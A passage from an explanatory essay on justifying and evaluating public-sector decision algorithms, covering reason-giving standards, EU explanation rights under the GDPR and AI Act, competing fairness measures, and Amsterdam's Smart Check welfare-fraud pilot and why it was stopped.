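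The council would learn more by comparing algorithms with different objectives. H, who lost a job last month, ranks below five other applicants on shelter nights, risk of death and public cost, so H would not get one of the three flats however the council weighted those measures. The nurse, the shelter manager and the treasurer could all defend that refusal.

B's refusal, unlike H's, depends on the objective, so B has a reason to challenge the measure. H can usefully check the facts in the record, but could still object that all three measures miss something, such as the chance that quick help would prevent years of homelessness. The council should tell each refused applicant whether their refusal depended on the objective.

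### What officials owe in reasons

An agency that cannot give reasons for its decisions has a problem even if no one complains. In an opinion that the Hague court quoted, the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, warned that an authority that relies partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions. The Council reasoned that people who use such a system do not understand why it finds a link between two facts.

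The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a standard for the reasons themselves. They studied how health insurers decide which treatments to cover, which is also a decision about who goes without. People who disagree about principles can still accept such limits as legitimate, they argued, if the decision-maker meets four conditions:

- It publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
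- It relies on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant.
- It hears appeals and revises decisions when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Somebody makes sure that it meets the other three conditions.

Under this standard, the council has to give B reasons that he can recognise as relevant, even if he would weigh them differently and remains unpersuaded. "Long periods without a home do lasting harm" is such a reason, while "Rough sleepers seldom vote" is not. "We already had the shelter records" is a weaker reason than the first, because it explains the council's choice without showing that the choice was good for anybody.

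Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations can also lead people to hold the wrong party responsible. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, in which people blame someone after judging the reasons behind that person's conduct. If software appears to give its own reasons, people may blame the software and overlook those who designed it.

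Lima and colleagues also fear that explanations make refused people seem in control of the outcome. When the council tells B that he would have got a flat with more nights in shelters, the refusal can start to look like his own fault. Buszydlik and colleagues are more hopeful about this kind of advice, because welfare recipients can reasonably do some things that lower their risk scores, such as keeping appointments. They can both be right, because the advice helps people who can follow it and would be better off if they did, but it would harm B if he spent months in a shelter only to raise his score. The letters above use "we counted" and "we decided" partly to make clear that the council chose the measure.

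Lima and colleagues recommend models that people can understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. This is good advice for a small system, but Buszydlik and colleagues doubt it would have been enough in Rotterdam, because even a simple formula becomes unreadable with 315 inputs.

### Whether explanations make refusals easier to accept

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports experiments with two hypothetical decisions, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased people's trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection did. But the effects varied between the two cases, so an agency cannot rely on them.

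*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, a 2019 paper by political scientists led by Peter Esaiasson, is less encouraging. In a large set of experiments, fair procedures made some difference to whether people accepted a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted mattered far more. The experiments were not about algorithms, but if the result carries over, even an excellent letter will leave many people in B's position opposed to the decision.

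Neither study compared the three kinds of letter. People who dispute the objective may care little about even a clear account of the model's output. The council could test this by randomly choosing which letter each refused applicant receives first and sending the other two a few weeks later. It should not judge the letters only by whether people accept the decision, because a misleading letter might persuade them to. It could also count the errors people found in their records and check whether they know what they would need to challenge.

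Blame is another possible outcome to measure. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems and human judges about equally for bail decisions. They also argue that explanations increase the blame people direct at the software, but they did not test this.

### What the law requires

European law mostly requires agencies and companies to explain an algorithm's output. The leading ruling, from February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, although the customer's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The customer relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

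The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains what counts as meaningful. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to state the extent to which different data would have changed the result, as the letter about B's prediction does. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise or intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

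The ruling gives people a way to challenge a decision, but the press release contains nothing about justifying the objective. A council could probably comply by telling B how it predicted his shelter nights, without explaining why it counted them.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems in the law's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the right applies even if a human makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule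 on automated decisions covers only those made without human involvement.

This right seems to apply already, but an agency could argue that it has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply as well. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, but provisions that they did not delay began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the delayed rules, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a list of the amendments, records no change to it. A&O Shearman also give August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which adds to the uncertainty for someone refused a public service.

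The AI Act's rules on technical documentation come closest to requiring an account of the objective. The developer of a high-risk system must record what the system is "designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them (text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Much of what B wants to know could be in that file, but Article 86 does not clearly entitle him to see it. A council in the EU could attach the relevant page to his letter without waiting for a court to decide whether he is entitled to it.

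## Judging results and revising the objective

A year after giving its three flats to A, E and I, the council wants to know whether the algorithm worked. All three tenants have kept their flats and stayed out of shelters. The council chose them because they were likely to spend the most nights in shelters, so the year was a success by the council's own objective, even though B, who had heart failure and slept rough, died in February.

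B's death is weak evidence that the nurse was right to want applicants ranked by danger, though she takes it as proof. B had a 12% chance of dying, and the model's estimates might have been right for everyone. But the council's score is no evidence against her, because it counts only nights in shelters and would be the same if B had lived.

### Verdicts that survive any result

More data does not always help settle a policy dispute. In Rittel and Webber's example of a city that hired more police, supporters could defend the hiring even though offences rose along with arrests. Scientists reject a hypothesis if something it implies does not happen, but people in a policy dispute can also insist that the effect did occur, or blame its absence on something else and keep the hypothesis.

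Rittel and Webber gave only the replies of people who supported the hiring, but its opponents have just as many.

| What the city records | Someone who wanted more police | Someone who wanted fewer |
|---|---|---|
| More arrests, more offences | The police are catching people, and crime would have risen further without them | The police prevented nothing and gave more residents a criminal record |
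| More arrests, fewer offences | The hiring worked | Crime was falling anyway, and residents paid for the hiring in arrests |
| Fewer arrests, more offences | The city hired too few | More police do not prevent crime |
| Fewer arrests, fewer offences | The patrols deterred people | The job market improved |

Any of these replies could be true. A randomised trial of extra patrols could rule out a few of them, but it could not settle whether the benefits of the patrols justified the arrests.

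### Two measures of the same gap

People who agree on a criterion can still reach opposite conclusions if they calculate it differently. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show how this happens when an agency rations help between categories of people, such as families and single adults. They compare two common rules. Let B be the number of places and nᵢ the number of people in category i.

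- **Strict order:** the agency serves the whole of the first category, then the second, and so on. In the category where places run out, each person's chance is (B − places already given out) ÷ nᵢ. Everyone ranked higher gets a place, and everyone ranked lower gets nothing.
- **Weighted shares:** each category gets a fixed share wᵢ of the places, so each person's chance is wᵢB ÷ nᵢ, up to a maximum of 1.

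A group such as women usually has members in several categories. The average of all the women's chances is the share of women who can expect a place. Subtracting the men's share from the women's gives the absolute gap, and dividing one by the other gives the ratio. Moon and Guha use the logarithm of the ratio, so that being twice as likely and half as likely are equally far from zero.

In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for temporary housing. Forty of the women and ten of the men apply on behalf of families, and the rest are single. Strict order puts families first. Weighted shares give families 40% of the places and single people 60%.

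| Places | Strict order: women, men | Gap (points) | Ratio | Weighted shares: women, men | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 70%, 55% | 15 | 1.27 | 70%, 55% | 15 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 40%, 10% | 30 | 4 | 28%, 22% | 6 | 1.27 |
| 25 | 20%, 5% | 15 | 4 | 14%, 11% | 3 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 8%, 2% | 6 | 4 | 5.6%, 4.4% | 1.2 | 1.27 |

If the council uses strict order and cuts the programme from 125 places to 10, an official can report that the gap between women and men has narrowed from 15 points to 6. A charity for homeless men can reply that women used to be 1.27 times as likely as men to get a place and are now four times as likely. Both are correct. The official could then answer that men used to be 1.5 times as likely as women to go without a place (45% against 30%) and are now only 1.07 times as likely (98% against 92%).

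Weighted shares keep the ratio of places at 1.27 throughout, because a cut reduces everyone's chances in the same proportion. But with 50 places, 30 of the 50 families don't get one, whereas strict order would have housed them all. If more families apply under strict order, each takes a place from the single people ranked below them. Fixed shares prevent this, but families then compete with one another.

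Moon and Guha argue that policymakers may find the absolute gap acceptable, while people waiting for help compare their chances with other people's and so experience the ratio. This is plausible, but they did not ask anyone who was waiting. They also warn that strict order can produce "explosive" disparities when resources are scarce. That happens only if one group has hardly anyone in the top category. In the example above, the ratio never rises above 4, however few places remain.

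Moon and Guha's own case is milder still. They used October 2024 data on the shelter population of a large North American city and assumed that 5% of people would get housing, with families first. About 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get a home, making refugee claimants 26% more likely to get one. Weights of 70% for families and 30% for single adults, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily, halve the difference to 13%.

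Readers cannot use either measure to decide whether families should come first, or to detect that the council in the example cut 92% of the places. An agency should publish how many people in each group did and did not get help, so that anyone can calculate the gap they care about.

### Evaluating decisions and outcomes

Developers usually test a predictive system by comparing its scores with outcomes in past records. Liu and colleagues propose evaluating it as a change in policy instead. They want evaluators to ask how the scores change the decisions of the people who see them, how those decisions change outcomes for the people affected, and whether introducing the system improves those outcomes overall.

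The standard test of a risk score measures its accuracy, so it cannot detect a racial disparity that arises from how judges use the score. A June 2011 law in Kentucky required judges to consider a pre-trial risk score and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond unless they gave a reason. Liu and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Albright that examined judges' decisions before and after the law. Before the law, the gap between Black and white defendants was negligible. Afterwards, judges became more lenient overall, but the increase in releases without a cash bond was 25% smaller for Black defendants, even after allowing for differences between judges.

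Past decisions also leave gaps in the outcome data that a standard test needs. A bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans, and a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have shown up for trial if released. Researchers have found that testing lending algorithms only on approved applicants gives misleading estimates of how accurate and fair the algorithms are for all applicants.

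Following the steps from score to outcome can also show what to fix. If staff ignore a system's advice, as the Swiss caseworkers mostly did, the agency needs to find out how they decide. If staff already act on good predictions, the agency may need to offer a better programme. Even a poor prediction might help by making staff more consistent or increasing oversight. Few agencies have this kind of evidence. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits five years of real decisions involving a public employment agency's system, notes that independent evaluations of such systems in use are rare.

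Someone must still choose Y under this proposal. Liu and colleagues define evaluation as measuring the gap between what people expect of a system and what it does, and they list stating those expectations clearly as a separate challenge. They suggest checking whether a conclusion holds for several outcome measures, such as new arrests and missed court dates. This works well when the outcomes are imperfect measures of the same goal. If a risk score reduces the number of people in jail but more of those released commit crimes, the two results concern different goals, and averaging them would hide the dispute.

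Evidence can narrow a dispute over outcomes when people disagree partly about what causes them. American car insurers use credit scores to predict claims. The industry attributed the link between scores and claims to irresponsibility, while policymakers worried that it came from low income. The two explanations differ morally, and research could help establish which is right. Liu and colleagues recommend drawing diagrams of the assumed causes to show where people disagree.

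### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to select welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Applicants may also have to wait longer for money they urgently need.

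Amsterdam gave journalists its algorithm's code and ran their tests on its data. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than its caseworkers. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

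Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. In the Algorithm Register's public entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city explained that an enforcement officer would check each flagged application before anyone investigated it, and that another employee would make the final decision.

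To test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. The table shows how the first model performed on four possible definitions.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
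| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. Judging by the figures, investigators found something worth pursuing in about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure can widen it on another. The rates may also reflect bias, since the city admitted that staff judged cases subjectively.

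The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates who advised the city, did not. The developers removed age and some other variables in response to the council's criticism, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everyone's personal data was disproportionate.

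The city then ran the model on recent applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training until the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, as did the gap between parents and other applicants.

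In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation would find something hardly changed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal of the bias.

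Chance may explain part of the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 40 out of 800 men, for example, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 49 out of 800. With numbers that small, two groups with the same underlying error rate would differ by nine or more about a third of the time.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

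### Why the pilot did not settle the argument

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective". The account on Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, is more favourable. It says that in the city's final evaluation the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, though the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

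Part of the problem is that the city had no proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The two accounts may refer to different steps, since an officer checked the applications the model had flagged. Nobody independently screened all 1,600 applications in the old way, so the city could compare the pilot only with earlier results, which may have come from a different mix of applicants.

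Sorting the results by criterion shows which disagreements a better trial could have resolved.

| Criterion | Who cared about it | What the pilot showed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer investigations | The welfare department | Mostly an increase, according to Lighthouse Reports |
| Fewer needless investigations | The welfare department | An improvement according to Openresearch.amsterdam, but not Lighthouse Reports |
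| Certainty that the model does not discriminate | The alderman | The city could not establish this |
| Less bias than caseworkers | Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project | The city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same period to compare |
| No profiling of all applicants to find a few frauds | The Participation Council | Any pilot would have broken this condition |
| Better value than hiring more staff | Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor | The city did not test this |

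Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. A longer trial with a comparison group could have answered the questions about investigations and relative bias, but it would not have persuaded the Participation Council or Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and thought the whole idea was wrong.

Berkers pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to caseworkers who were also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old system discriminated and said the council had always thought so. She saw this as a reason to reform the old system, while Berkers thought the new system should be judged against the old one.

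### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Amsterdam tested its system more thoroughly than many governments do. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. An agency could improve on Amsterdam's approach as follows:

1. **Write down each party's criteria before the launch.** Each party states what it will measure, for which groups, over what period and by which formula. It also says what result would change its mind. The welfare department might have asked for 10% fewer investigations with no drop in the number of errors found. The Participation Council might have answered that no result would change its mind, and the city would then have known that it had to deal with that objection politically before paying for a pilot.
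2. **Run the old method at the same time.** The agency assigns applications at random to the algorithm or to caseworkers. Investigators then check a sample from each, including applications that nobody flagged, without knowing who screened them. Otherwise the agency cannot tell how many errors each method missed.
3. **Report every criterion separately.** The report gives numbers of people and margins of error. A single overall score would need weights, and those are part of the dispute.
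4. **Set stopping conditions.** The agency names the harm that would end the trial early, the date on which it ends anyway and the smallest benefit that would justify continuing. Requiring certainty that there is no bias would stop nearly every trial, because no number of cases can prove that a difference is exactly zero. The parties can instead agree on the largest difference they would accept and work out how many cases they need to detect it. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many.
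5. **Name who can change the objective.** Technical staff can correct faulty data. Only an accountable body can change a weight, a fairness measure or the target, and it publishes the date and its reasons. Amsterdam's council members first heard of Smart Check in the month when the city planned to start the pilot. An expiry date, like the one on the revised lung score, forces that body to decide again.

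Some people will think of new criteria only when they see results, as Boston's parents did when they saw the new school times. The agency should add these criteria to the report and mark them as late additions, so that readers can consider that someone may have chosen a criterion because it gave a convenient answer.

### Small revisions and the risk of lock-in

After seeing the results, the agency has to decide how much to change. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best-known case for small changes in a 1959 essay on "muddling through". He argued that officials cannot rank all their values in advance or foresee every consequence, so they should compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. They can predict the effects of a small change more easily and correct a mistake before it does much damage. People can also agree on a change without agreeing on why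 they want it. Lindblom's example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals supported as welfare and conservatives supported as a way to reduce union demands for private pensions.

This suits an objective function well. The council could raise the weight on danger by five points, see who gets the next flats, and then adjust the weight again. The nurse and the treasurer might accept each change even if they still disagree about what "need" means.

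Rittel and Webber objected that "Marginal improvement does not guarantee overall improvement". If an agency works on a problem at too low a level, success may make the larger problem harder to deal with. Their example was computerised administration, which makes an organisation harder to change, partly because the people who control the information gain power and may resist changes to their own roles.

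Small steps can also lead away from a better policy. Suppose a council spends £1 million on hostels, which keep 100 people indoors at £10,000 each. Flats would cost £7,000 per person, plus £200,000 for a support team, however many flats there are. Moving £100,000 out of hostels closes ten beds and does not cover the cost of the team. Moving £300,000 closes 30 beds and houses 14 people in flats, so 84 people are indoors. Moving the whole budget would house 114. The total stays below 100 until the council has moved about two-thirds of the money, so a council that judged each step by its total would go back to hostels.

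Moving everything at once is risky if the estimate is wrong. At £9,000 per person, the council would house only 89 people after closing its hostels. A small trial of flats can reduce this risk if the council judges it by the cost of each extra flat instead of the total number of people indoors. The trial is small in Lindblom's sense because the council can stop it cheaply, but it tests a different policy rather than an adjustment to the old one.

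Smart Check gives each side some support. Because it was a pilot, the city could end it before dismantling the old process. An earlier welfare scoring system in Amsterdam and Leiden, the Fraud Scorecard, dated back more than 20 years. It assessed applicants using their education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender, although the cities eventually dropped it too.

When Smart Check's developers removed variables and changed the weights of past cases, they were only improving how the city chose whom to investigate. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Small adjustments to Smart Check would not have produced such an algorithm, because it would need data on people who had never applied.

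The old process has proved hard to change too. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

An agency can revise weights in small steps as long as the parties still accept the description of the problem. It should review that description separately, on a fixed date, even if the scores are improving. Until that review, it needs to keep some staff who can make the decisions without the algorithm, and a contract it can end. For the flats, the council could adjust the weights every year and, every third year, reopen the question of what the flats are for. Someone who does not run the algorithm should lead that review.
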